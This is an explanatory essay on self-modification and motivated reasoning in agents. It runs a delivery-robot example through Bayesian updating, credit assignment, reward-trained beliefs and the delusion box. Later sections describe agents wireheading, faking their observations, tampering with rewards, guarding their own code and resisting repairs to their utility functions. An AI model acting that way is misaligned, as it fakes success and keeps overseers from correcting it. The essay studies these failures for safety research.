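# Should an Agent Be Able to Change Its Own Beliefs? Self-Modification and Motivated Reasoning

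## How an agent's goals can reach its beliefs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People, chess programs and delivery robots are all agents. An agent that does more than react to its surroundings needs beliefs about them, because the value of an action depends on its consequences. Textbook theories of rational choice keep these beliefs separate from the agent's goals. The agent forms its beliefs from evidence, then uses its goals to decide what to do.

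In actual agents, goals can influence beliefs. People talk themselves into believing that a lump is harmless or that a failing business will recover, and an artificial agent with access to its own memory could in principle write anything there. But goals are also useful in thinking, because an agent has to decide which problem to think about and for how long. Philosophers, psychologists and designers of learning machines have all faced the question of how far an agent's goals should be able to influence what it believes.

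### The parts of an agent

An agent's world model represents how the world is and what would follow from each action. Its goals give every outcome a score. The planner uses the world model to predict the outcomes of each available action and picks the one whose outcomes score best. The learning rule changes the other parts based on experience.

The world model and whatever updates it make up the agent's epistemic system, which forms its beliefs and predictions. The goals and the planner belong to the instrumental system, which chooses actions to reach the goals. The two systems are defined by what they do, and we shouldn't expect them to be physically separate in a brain or a large neural network.

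Suppose a delivery robot comes to a river. It must choose between an old bridge and a longer road around, without knowing whether the bridge will hold its weight.

### Credence and evidence

What the robot has, in place of knowledge, is a credence: the probability an agent assigns to a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). One reading of the number, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out, treats it as an estimate of the claim's truth value, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The closer the estimate comes to the truth value, the more accurate it is. When exactly one of two claims must be true, the credences in them have to add up to 1:

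Cr(holds) + Cr(fails) = 1

The robot gives credence 0.6 to the bridge holding, and so 0.4 to its failing.

Here is one way it could have arrived at 0.6. Suppose its records show that three quarters of bridges of this type hold under its weight, so that it starts with a credence of 0.75. Then its camera picks up rust on the cables. Rust shows on 40 per cent of the bridges that hold and on 80 per cent of those that fail. Bayes' theorem gives the credence in a hypothesis H once the agent has evidence E:

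Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

Out of 1,000 bridges, 750 hold, and 300 of those are rusty; the other 250 fail, and 200 of those are rusty. The robot is looking at one of the 500 rusty bridges, and 300 of those hold, so the probability that its bridge will hold is 0.6. The robot sets the probability of everything the evidence rules out (here, the clean bridges) to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1. Philosophers call this conditionalization, or Bayesian updating. The rust is bad news for a robot with a parcel to deliver, but the calculation doesn't include the value of the parcel or how bad it would be to fall into the river.

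Bayesian updating is an idealisation that, on its usual reading, allows no change of credence without new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a case that does not fit. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in his theory, though he had observed nothing new. Thinking alone changed his credence, and an agent can direct its thinking one way or another.

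### From credence to choice

To decide whether to cross, the robot needs utilities as well as a credence. Utilities are numbers that measure how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. Crossing has a utility of 10 if the bridge holds, because the parcel arrives early, and −50 if it fails, because the robot ends up in the river. The detour has a utility of 4 either way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each outcome's weight is its probability given the act.

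EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The sum is over all outcomes o. For crossing, it is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = 6 − 20 = −14.

| Act | Bridge holds (credence 0.6) | Bridge fails (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −50 | −14 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |

So the robot takes the detour, although it thinks the bridge will probably hold. Let p be its credence that the bridge holds. Crossing is then worth 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50, and the detour is worth 4, so crossing is better when p is greater than 0.9 and equally good when p is exactly 0.9.

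The goals have a large but innocent effect here, because they set the threshold for crossing without changing the credence. A waterproof robot that loses only 4 when the bridge fails would need a credence of just over 0.57 to cross. At 0.6 it would cross, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 is 4.4, even though both robots have the same beliefs about the bridge. The encyclopedia entry has a similar case with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. Two sets of utilities rank being dry and unburdened, dry and burdened, and wet in the same order, but taking the umbrella is better under one set and leaving it is better under the other, because the gaps between the utilities differ in size.

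Philosophers disagree about how to interpret "the probability of an outcome given an act" when the act is evidence about the state of the world. This dispute does not affect the bridge example, where the soundness of the cables does not depend on what the robot decides and the main rival definitions agree. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it, including risk aversion.

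### Learning from what happened and learning from reward

Predictive learning moves an agent's model towards what the agent observed, whether or not the agent welcomed the observation. If the robot predicts that a bridge will hold and then sees it collapse under a cart, predictive learning lowers the robot's confidence that similar bridges will hold. Bayesian updating and training a neural network to predict the next frame of a video are both forms of predictive learning.

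Reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely in future, and whatever preceded a low one less likely. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a trip to Lion Country that ends in a mauling. The trip was worse than expected, so the brain gives less weight to the plan of going there. This can happen without a decision. For example, someone with an injured foot may start to walk oddly without noticing, because their normal gait has been hurting.

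In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes compares such a learning rule to a dim-witted demon with access to an agent's desires. When the agent attaches 10 points of desire to a situation and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon edits the desires to shrink the gap. It doesn't know what the desires mean or where rewards come from, but it can use rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time.

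Learning to predict and learning to act provide different feedback. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Abram Demski, 2019) points out that a predictor that has seen the outcome can correct itself towards what it saw. An agent learning to act gets a score only for the action it took. The robot that goes round by the road scores 4 and never finds out what it would have scored by taking the bridge.

An agent can also learn to predict reward. In a common design called actor-critic learning, one component (the critic) learns to forecast how much reward lies ahead, and another (the actor) learns to choose actions, using changes in that forecast as feedback. The critic's forecasts are about reward, but it is trained to make them accurate, so a correct forecast of low reward counts as a success.

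### Beliefs with a motive

Psychologists have studied how goals influence beliefs for much longer than computer scientists have, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants to reach it. Ziva Kunda's review *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) proposed that motivation works through the strategies people use to search their memory, construct beliefs and evaluate them. In her account, people who want to be accurate tend to use the strategies that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer tend to use those most likely to produce it. Kunda also proposed that people reach the conclusion they want only to the extent that they can construct a justification that looks reasonable.

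Wishful thinking is narrower. It means raising one's credence in a claim because it would be good if the claim were true. The robot would be thinking wishfully if it raised its credence that the bridge will hold from 0.6 to 0.95 because an early delivery would be valuable. Crossing would then appear to be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50, or 7, and the robot would set out even though the cables were as rusty as before.

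People can be motivated to hold unpleasant beliefs as well as cheerful ones. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, contrasts two accounts of how a person comes to believe that it is raining. On the older account, the belief depends only on prior expectations and new evidence. On the other, it also depends on desires, so a person who longs for a walk will judge the weather differently from one who does not. Rigoli models the second account in two stages. The person first updates by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, then unconsciously calculates the expected value of accepting each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the highest value becomes the conscious belief. In one example, the evidence leaves a person with a probability of only 0.2 that the climate has been changing dramatically. Accepting this hypothesis is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 +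 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the rival hypothesis has an expected value of only 2, the person believes that the climate has been changing dramatically.

If a human traveller with the robot's payoffs goes through the same two stages, the traveller ends up believing that the bridge will fail, even though the evidence favours its holding by 0.6 to 0.4. This is because accepting that the bridge will fail and going round is worth 4, while accepting that it will hold and crossing is worth −14. The payoffs have made the traveller's belief more pessimistic. Rigoli acknowledges that how much motivation contributes to human beliefs is still in dispute.

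Psychologists use the term cognitive dissonance for the discomfort they think people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Changing the belief may relieve it. According to Newcastle University's guide to *cognitive dissonance theory*, the discomfort arises when two related thoughts clash, and the greater the dissonance, the stronger the pressure to reduce it. A commuter who drives over a bridge every day and then reads an engineer's warning about it can change route or decide that engineers always exaggerate. In the second case, the commuter adjusts their beliefs to fit what they are already doing.

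### May the instrumental system alter the model it acts on?

This question hardly comes up in the standard mathematics, because the agent is separate from the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can press buttons and watch the screen, but nothing in the game can rearrange his brain. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so her actions can change her own mind. A robot is in Emmy's position, because its credence of 0.6 is stored in a memory chip that is as much a part of the world as the bridge.

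Such an agent is capable of self-modification, which means changing its own beliefs, goals, learning rule or code. Self-modification may be harmless or even necessary, as when an agent learns a language. A well-known bad case is wireheading, in which an agent secures a reward signal by tampering with how the signal is produced instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. A robot that wrote "parcel delivered" into its own reward counter would be wireheading, even if it still correctly believed that the parcel was on its back.

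The terms now used to discuss this question come from Demski's 2019 essay on credit assignment, the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy, and from the discussion under it. Demski conjectured that a learning agent may need an "incorruptible" epistemic system that supplies feedback to the instrumental system. Demski was unhappy with this idea because practical concerns have to enter somewhere if the agent is to predict the things that matter and ration its computing power. A protected belief layer, in this sense, is an epistemic system that the instrumental system cannot freely alter and that reward does not train. Byrnes applied the division between epistemic and instrumental systems to animal brains in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021).

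Whether such a layer is needed, and what it would have to keep out, depends on how goals influence beliefs. Goals can change a credence directly, or they can change the inputs to the updating calculation without changing the calculation itself.

- Reward can train the beliefs: if noticing rust leads to disappointment, a learning rule that discourages whatever came before the disappointment may discourage noticing rust.
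- The agent can edit its beliefs deliberately, as the robot would if it overwrote the stored 0.6 with 0.95.
- Planning can distort beliefs, when the robot works out a plan on the assumption that the bridge holds and the assumption then lingers as a forecast.
- The agent picks its evidence, and may inspect only the sounder end of the bridge or stop inspecting after the first good reading.
- It also picks its thoughts, and can spend an hour on reasons why old cables last and a minute on reasons why they snap.
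- Its goals decide what it models in the first place, so that a delivery robot may represent the strength of the bridge in detail and have no beliefs at all about the fish underneath.

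## Why reward should not train beliefs

Reward can distort an agent's beliefs even when the agent plans nothing, if the same learning rule adjusts both its behaviour and its world model. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues for keeping these two kinds of learning separate, starting from a difference in the feedback each gets.

### The gradient gap

A system needs some indication of which way to change in order to learn. Machine-learning researchers call this direction a gradient, and it gives the change to each adjustable number in the system that would improve the result. Demski claims that prediction gets its gradients "for free" and that action does not.

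Suppose the robot measures the error of its credence p by (p − x)², where x is 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it fails. The slope of this error is 2(p − x). At a credence of 0.6, the slope is 1.2 if a cart brings the bridge down, so lowering p reduces the error. If the cart gets across, the slope is −0.8, so raising p reduces it. The observation determines the direction of the correction.

Now suppose the robot takes the road and earns 4. That is 6 less than it would have earned by crossing the bridge if the bridge had held, and 54 more than if the bridge had failed. The reward is 4 in both cases, so it can't show whether the robot should take the road more or less often. Timing makes this harder, because an agent may make the decisive move at step 12 and receive the reward at step 32, after many unrelated moves.

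Demski calls this the gradient gap. Actor-critic learning closes it by using gradients from prediction, since the actor learns from changes in the critic's forecast of reward. Suppose the robot chooses between the bridge and the road by coin toss, and its critic has learned that crossing the bridge is worth −14 on average and taking the road is worth 4. The forecast at the fork is therefore −5. When the robot rolls onto the bridge, the forecast drops by 9, and the learning rule makes crossing less likely. When it turns onto the road, the forecast rises by 9, and the rule makes taking the road more likely. The robot gets this feedback before it reaches the far bank, and the feedback is the same whether or not the bridge holds that day.

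The arrangement only works if the critic is accurate. Suppose reward also trained the critic, by reinforcing high forecasts. The critic might end up forecasting 10 for crossing, as if the bridge always held. The forecast at the fork would then be 7, rolling onto the bridge would raise it by 3, and the actor would learn to cross. On average, each crossing would earn the robot 18 less than taking the road. The actor could not correct the mistake, because all its feedback comes from the critic.

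For this reason, Demski conjectures that a learner needs two levels, with a protected epistemic system supplying the gradients for the instrumental one.

### An economy of rules

Demski's historical example is classifier systems, a family of programs that had no such division. The computer scientist John Holland began work on them in the 1970s. A classifier system consists of many small if-then rules. Some rules act on the world, while others post internal messages, such as "bridge weak", that further rules react to. These messages function much like beliefs, and the system reinforces the rules that post them according to how much reward they lead to.

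*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) explains how rules pass strength to one another. Each rule has a strength, which estimates how useful it is. Rules whose conditions are met bid for the right to act, and the highest bidders win. A rule bids a fraction of its strength, perhaps an eighth, adjusted for how specific its condition is. A winning rule gives up its bid to the rules whose messages it reacted to. When the environment provides a reward, the rules active at that moment share it. Over many repetitions, strength passes back from the rule that earned the reward to the earlier rules that made it possible.

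Holland considered a rule that tries to "parasitize" another by sending it a message without doing the groundwork that the other rule needs. The second rule often can't act, and when it can't, the parasite loses the strength it bid and receives nothing in return, so it gradually weakens. Holland left aside the case in which a useful rule and a useless one are active at the same time.

That case is easy to construct for the delivery robot. Suppose, ignoring specificity, that one rule responds to "bridge weak" by taking the road, which earns 4. Its strength settles at 32, where its bid of 4 equals its income. The bid goes to a detector rule that posts "bridge weak" when the camera detects rust. Suppose we then add a rule that posts "bridge weak" at every bridge, so its message carries no information. At rusty bridges the two rules split the 4 equally, and at clean bridges the new rule gets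 all of it. Half the bridges in the robot's records are rusty, so the new rule earns 3 on average. Its strength settles at about 24, higher than the rust detector's, which falls to 16.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blamed the failures of classifier systems on this kind of sharing. When several rules share a reward, any rule can profit by being active at the right moment, even if its action makes the result worse. In their system, Hayek, one program at a time owned the whole world and sold it to the next by auction, and every payment went from a buyer to a seller. Starting from random code, Hayek learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with target stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods reached at most 8 blocks. When they picked auction winners at random, in proportion to their bids, Hayek never got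 past 6 blocks. When they let programs create money, the programs learned to do so and left the hard puzzles unsolved.

The history is less favourable to Demski than it first appears. Hayek had no protected belief layer, and its programs survived on profit alone, so at least some of the trouble with Holland's system came from the payment rules Holland used. Prediction still played a part in Hayek, because a program's bid was in effect an estimate of how much the world would be worth after the program had acted, and a program that kept bidding too much lost its money. Similar market rules are back in use. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which AI agents bid virtual money for the chance to act.

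A different repair comes much closer to Demski's two levels. Bull explains in *Learning Classifier Systems* that Stewart Wilson's XCS (1995) judged rules by how accurately they predicted their payoff, instead of by the payoff they received. A rule that correctly predicts a low payoff for crossing rusty bridges does well in XCS. The system then uses the predictions to choose its actions. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* identifies the strong overgeneral rule as the "Achilles' heel" of payoff-based systems. Such a rule earns so much in the situations it suits that it also wins in situations where it is wrong. XCS appears to adapt and generalise well where the older payoff-based systems did not. Bull notes that the first classifier system Holland built, in 1978, had also judged rules mainly by how accurately they predicted reward.

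### Ned and the spider

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, passes credit back along chains by calculating how much each connection contributed to a result. The method is mathematically sound, and a rule that contributed nothing would get no credit. Steven Byrnes's thought experiment in *Reward Is Not Enough* shows why this does not make it safe to train beliefs on reward.

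Byrnes imagines a human brain redesigned so that, whenever something very bad happens, backpropagation adjusts every synapse to make the bad thing less likely in similar situations. Ned, who has this brain, goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards camping appeals to him less, which is what the designer wanted. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

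All three changes follow from the same calculation. Ned gets a fright only if he goes camping, opens his eyes and recognises the spider. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of a fright is their product, 0.36. Lowering any of them lowers the product, so the learning rule lowers them all, even though only going camping less often makes Ned less likely to meet a spider.

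A spider can bite Ned whether or not he recognises it, so bites might teach him to look if they came often enough. But bites are rare, and he gets a fright every time he recognises a spider.

The waterproof robot, which loses only 4 when a bridge fails, has the same difficulty. Before it looks at the cables, its credence is 0.75 and it expects to earn 6.5 by crossing. If it sees rust, the forecast falls to 4.4. If it sees clean cables, the forecast rises to 8.6. A learning rule that punished whatever came before a fall in the forecast would punish the rust detector, although the bridge was just as weak before the robot looked. A detector that never reported rust would keep the forecast at 8.6 at every bridge, but the robot would still earn 6.5 on average. This doesn't harm the waterproof robot, because it crosses either way. But the original robot loses 50 when a bridge fails. With that detector,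 its credence would be 0.9 at every bridge, exactly its threshold for crossing, and if it crossed them all it would average −5, compared with 4 for taking the road.

Byrnes thinks that brains avoid Ned's problem by keeping the main reward signal away from much of their processing. On his account:

- Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction.
- Some higher-level sensory areas seem to have a separate reward signal for noticing important things, whether good or bad.
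- The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward signals, seem to do more or less no learning.
- The amygdala and several other regions that help with the calculation seem to have training signals of their own.

This is one writer's interpretation of the neuroscience, and the thought experiment does not depend on it. As an example of the resulting conflicts, Byrnes describes turning back from a narrow footbridge over a ravine because his brainstem reacts as if it were unsafe, even though he knows it is safe.

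His second item also shows that a reward signal need not bias perception. A signal that rewards noticing a spider as much as noticing a meal does not train the visual system to miss spiders. Byrnes describes a similar arrangement in songbirds. A bird needs to sing well, but it also needs to practise most when it sings badly, and no single reward signal can train both. The part of the brain that controls the notes therefore gets more reward for a better song, while the part that decides whether to practise gets more reward for practising when the song is bad.

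### Learning from reward alone

In the comments on Demski's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an existing algorithm, REINFORCE, learns to act from reward without a separate model. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, directly adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions. In Shah's view, adding a critic or other components only lets it learn from fewer samples.

Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, set out the mathematics behind the method. Let q be the probability of whatever the agent did and r the reward that followed. The gradient of the expected reward is then

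∇E[r] = E[r × ∇q / q]

The agent knows q because it set that probability itself, and it observes r. It doesn't need to know what reward its other options would have produced.

Suppose the robot again crosses with probability 0.5. Each delivery then changes the probability of crossing by the reward divided by 0.5, with the sign reversed when the robot takes the road.

| What happens | Share of deliveries | Reward | Push on crossing |
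|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses, bridge holds | 30% | 10 | +20 |
| Robot crosses, bridge fails | 20% | −50 | −100 |
| Robot takes the road | 50% | 4 | −8 |

The average push is 6 − 20 − 4 = −18, which is correct because crossing is worth 18 less than the road. The robot has learned to avoid the bridge without having any credence about it, although three deliveries in ten pushed it the wrong way.

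The pushes are noisy, though, with a standard deviation of about 43, more than twice the size of the average they are used to estimate. After 100 deliveries, the robot's estimate would still typically be off by about 4, and the robot would have fallen into the river about 20 times. With the accurate critic described earlier, a change of 9 in the forecast, divided by 0.5, gives a push of −18 on every delivery, whichever way the robot goes. Real critics are never this accurate, but Baxter and Bartlett confirm that the main reason for adding a critic is to reduce the variance of the estimates.

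Demski first replied that REINFORCE depends on dividing experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, so that only actions in the same episode can have caused a reward. An animal's life does not divide up this way. Shah then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward reinforces all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. He doubted that anyone could prove much about it, but Baxter and Bartlett had already analysed a rule like this and proved that it converges. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the weights fade, so the rule in effect covers about the last 1/(1 − β) steps. Its estimates are close to the true gradient if this span is longer than the environment's mixing time, which is roughly how long the environment's state continues to depend on where it started.

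A longer memory makes the estimate noisier. According to the companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the bias of the estimate is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by (1 − β), and its variance to 1/(1 − β)². Lengthening the memory from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore cuts the bias by a factor of 10 but multiplies the variance by 100.

Demski had thought of the fading weights as a crude built-in model of which actions cause which rewards. He came to accept that the undeserved punishments and rewards should cancel out over time, and called the method a plausible counterexample to his claim. He still had doubts about ergodicity, the assumption that the agent keeps returning to the same situations whatever it did before. The revised version of *The Credit Assignment Problem* says that policy gradients work, but that they need this assumption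 and give much noisier estimates. Demski adds that the real world may well be ergodic, but with a mixing time so long that the universe would run down before the estimates settled.

### Long lives that do not repeat

So reward alone can train an agent to act. Demski's remaining claim is about how much experience this takes, and about agents whose situations seldom recur. If a robot's first fall destroys it, it can't average over 20 falls, but it can learn from watching a cart fall through the bridge if it has a model to update.

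Recent work on language models supports this fairly well. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for training such models on sparse rewards. DeepSeek-R1 learned extended reasoning through GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that gives the same credit to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an answer, based only on whether the final answer was correct. This is a striking success for Shah's side, but DeepSeek-R1 had two advantages that a lone agent in the world lacks. It had already learned to predict text before the reward training began, and under GRPO it answered the same question many times, which supplied the repetition.

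The method works less well on longer tasks. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, the method gives dozens of correct later actions the same penalty. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which presents a critic trained for long tasks, notes that methods without critics often need tasks with repeated states, milestones or some other structure.

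Zhang also proves that it may be impossible to tell from an agent's records whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge when the river is low and takes the road when it is high, its log leaves out the river level, and every parcel arrives on time. Perhaps the bridge is always safe and the road would have been blocked on the low days, so crossing is the better policy. Or perhaps the road is always clear and the bridge would have failed on the high days, so the road is better. The log is the same in both cases, so no analysis of it could tell them apart. REINFORCE avoids this problem because it chooses at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the hidden river level. The robot has to take the bridge on some of the high days to find out whether it is safe then.

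Demski acknowledges that evolution works without a critic. It tests many genomes in parallel, and their reproductive success shows directly which did better. But evolution learns through the deaths of organisms, so an animal that has to learn within its own lifetime needs another source of gradients.

Current language models do not have the protected layer that Demski proposed. In a later essay, *Dream, Truth, & Good*, he complains that developers first train a network to imitate text, then use the same reward training to make it both truthful and helpful and harmless. He proposes separate layers instead, with one trained to predict text, one trained for truth, and one that relies on the truth layer to work out what is good. The essay reports no experiment, so we don't yet know whether such a model would be more accurate.

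### What a strict split leaves out

Demski was uneasy with the two-level design partly because it needs two learning procedures where one would be more elegant. He also doubted that an agent with separate aims for its beliefs and its actions would choose to stay that way. The robot illustrates his practical worries. If its world model learns only to predict the next camera image, the model may use more of its capacity for the ripples on the river than for the cables, because the ripples fill more of the picture.

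Allocating computing power raises the same problem. Another hour of stress calculations might make the robot's credence slightly more accurate, so a system that optimizes only for accuracy would always run them. The robot's goals determine whether the extra accuracy is worth delivering a parcel late, but a strict split keeps those goals out of its beliefs.

A critic partly avoids this problem because it predicts only reward, so it ignores the ripples unless they affect the delivery. The robot's goals determine what the critic predicts, but those predictions are still tested against observation. However, a critic is a narrow world model, and a robot that could predict only reward would have to start learning again if its goals changed.

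Demski worried that the obvious remedy, letting the instrumental system decide what the epistemic system studies and for how long, would allow the same kind of corruption that the parasites caused in Holland's economy. These decisions are also actions, so the gradient gap applies to them too. A robot that spends an hour on the cables learns what that hour was worth, but not what it would have gained by spending it on the road map.

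## Agents that can deliberately edit their inputs or beliefs

In Byrnes's thought experiment, Ned became worse at recognising spiders without deciding to. An agent that understands how it works could cause the same change deliberately, by interfering with its sensory inputs or rewriting its stored beliefs. Whether it would do so depends on what it is trying to maximise and on whether it evaluates plans using its current beliefs and goals or those it would have after the change.

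### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied interference with the senses using a hypothetical device called the delusion box. Every observation passes through the box before reaching the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions has one part that affects the world and another that programs the box. With such a box, the delivery robot could sit still while its camera image was replaced with a picture of the customer's doorstep.

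Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Such an agent considers every computable environment that fits its history, weighted by prior probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run it, but the idealisation is useful because we can't blame its failures on poor reasoning. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what gives them utility and how they weigh the future. They don't present all of their arguments as full proofs.

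The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it programs the box to report 1 every time. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

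The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations meet a fixed condition, and every step of delay halves the value. Suppose the condition is seeing the customer's doorstep, and the real trip takes five steps. The trip is then worth 1/32. If the box works, it can show the doorstep in one step, which is worth 1/2. The agent will therefore try the box if it assigns a probability above 1/16 to the box working.

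The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to feed itself a sequence that it can predict perfectly. Ring and Orseau support this by counting the mistakes the agent makes as it learns. A wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of how improbable the truth seemed at the start. If the environments that contain a box have a combined prior probability of one in a thousand, the agent needs about 10 mistakes to conclude that it has a box. If the particular world behind the box has a prior of one in 10³⁰, learning that world would take about 100 mistakes. The agent finds the box long before it understands the world, and then has no reason to go on learning.

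The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it gains most from observations it did not expect. It can't learn much from the output of a program it wrote itself, and running the program hides the outside world, from which it could learn more. Ring and Orseau conclude that an optimal agent of this type will not consistently use the delusion box, and they expect similar behavior from one that is still learning.

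### Predicting well and wanting to know

Knowing more about the world usually helps an agent predict it, but an agent that can influence what it has to predict can also make its predictions more accurate without learning anything. A robot that tapes over its camera will correctly predict a black image from then on, but it will learn nothing more about bridges.

This matters for the protected belief layer that Demski proposed. Predictive learning is harmless as long as the model has no control over what the agent observes. The problem arises when the part of the agent that chooses actions also aims for predictive accuracy. Training the robot's world model to reduce its prediction error is reasonable, but a planner with the same aim would use the tape.

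An agent can use the delusion box without believing anything false. Its history includes the programs it has sent to the box, so it can work out that the box is producing what it observes. It uses the box anyway because its utility depends on those observations. The reward-seeking agent can replace only the reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they lose information about the world.

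An agent that uses a delusion box to control its inputs still has to protect its code. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite that code. In one simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's original program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The optimal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. The prediction-seeking agent faces a dilemma, because watching for threats means letting in observations that it may fail to predict.

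Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It is the only one of the four agents whose goal concerns the world outside the box, but that goal is only to learn about it. A knowledge-seeking robot would leave its camera uncovered, but it would have no particular reason to deliver the parcel.

### Three ways of valuing the future

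The delusion box changes an agent's inputs but not the agent itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies what an agent would do if it could change itself. In the paper's model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of what the agent will be like at the next step. In one version, the agent chooses its next policy, the rule that selects an action given the history so far. In another, it chooses its next utility function. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make essentially any such change at any time, so an agent that leaves itself unchanged does so because it prefers to.

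They define three agents, which value an action at time t in different ways:

| Agent | Value of an action at time t |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(h_k) ] |
| Ignorant | E_same[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ] |
| Realistic | E_real[ Σ γ^(k−t) × u_t(h_k) ] |

Each sum runs over the steps k from t onwards, and h_k is the history up to the end of step k. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. The agent's current utility function is u_t, and u_(k+1) is the one it will have adopted by the end of step k. E_same is the expectation calculated as if the current policy will choose all later actions, while E_real includes the effect of any new policy the agent adopts. Utility is at most 1 per step, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

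The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. Everitt and colleagues prove that its optimal choice is to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Its total utility, measured by that function, is then the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens in the world.

The ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but when it forecasts, it does not account for how self-modification would affect its later actions. A theorem shows that modifying itself makes no difference to the value this agent calculates. It therefore has no incentive to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and it may damage itself by accident.

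The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it foresees how a modification would change its behaviour. If its initial policy is optimal, then every policy it later adopts will do equally well by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent set its utility function to a constant 1 by submitting a command instead of a move. The hedonistic agent submits the command. The realistic agent plays chess because its current utility function counts wins, and it foresees that its later self would have no reason to win after the change.

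However, a realistic agent may still use a delusion box. If its utility is whatever reward the chess program reports, hacking the program to report a win scores well by the agent's current utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule this out. A realistic agent also resists repairs to a badly specified utility function. Because exploring usually lowers expected utility, it may also remove its own tendency to explore, even if this leaves it with a mistaken model of the world.

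These theorems cover changes to an agent's policy and utility function, while its belief, the probability it assigns to each possible observation after a given history, stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues also assume that this belief is "modification-independent", meaning that the agent expects the same observations after any two histories that differ only in how it modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, and a reasonable one if the agent's internals have some integrity. But for a robot that stores its credences in rewritable memory, it comes close to assuming a protected belief layer from the start.

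The results still help somewhat with belief. If the robot overwrites its credence, it will in practice choose its actions by a different rule, and a realistic agent would evaluate that rule with its old belief. The theorems do not cover an agent that evaluates the change with its new belief, the way the hedonistic agent uses its new utility function.

### Tampering with belief

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) considered that agent while looking for a remedy for the delusion box. In their toy example, an agent is rewarded for moving diamonds into a goal area and can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. If the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the camera's image, the pictures increase it. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2012 that reward should instead depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. The pictures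 then add no reward, provided the agent keeps track of where the real diamonds are.

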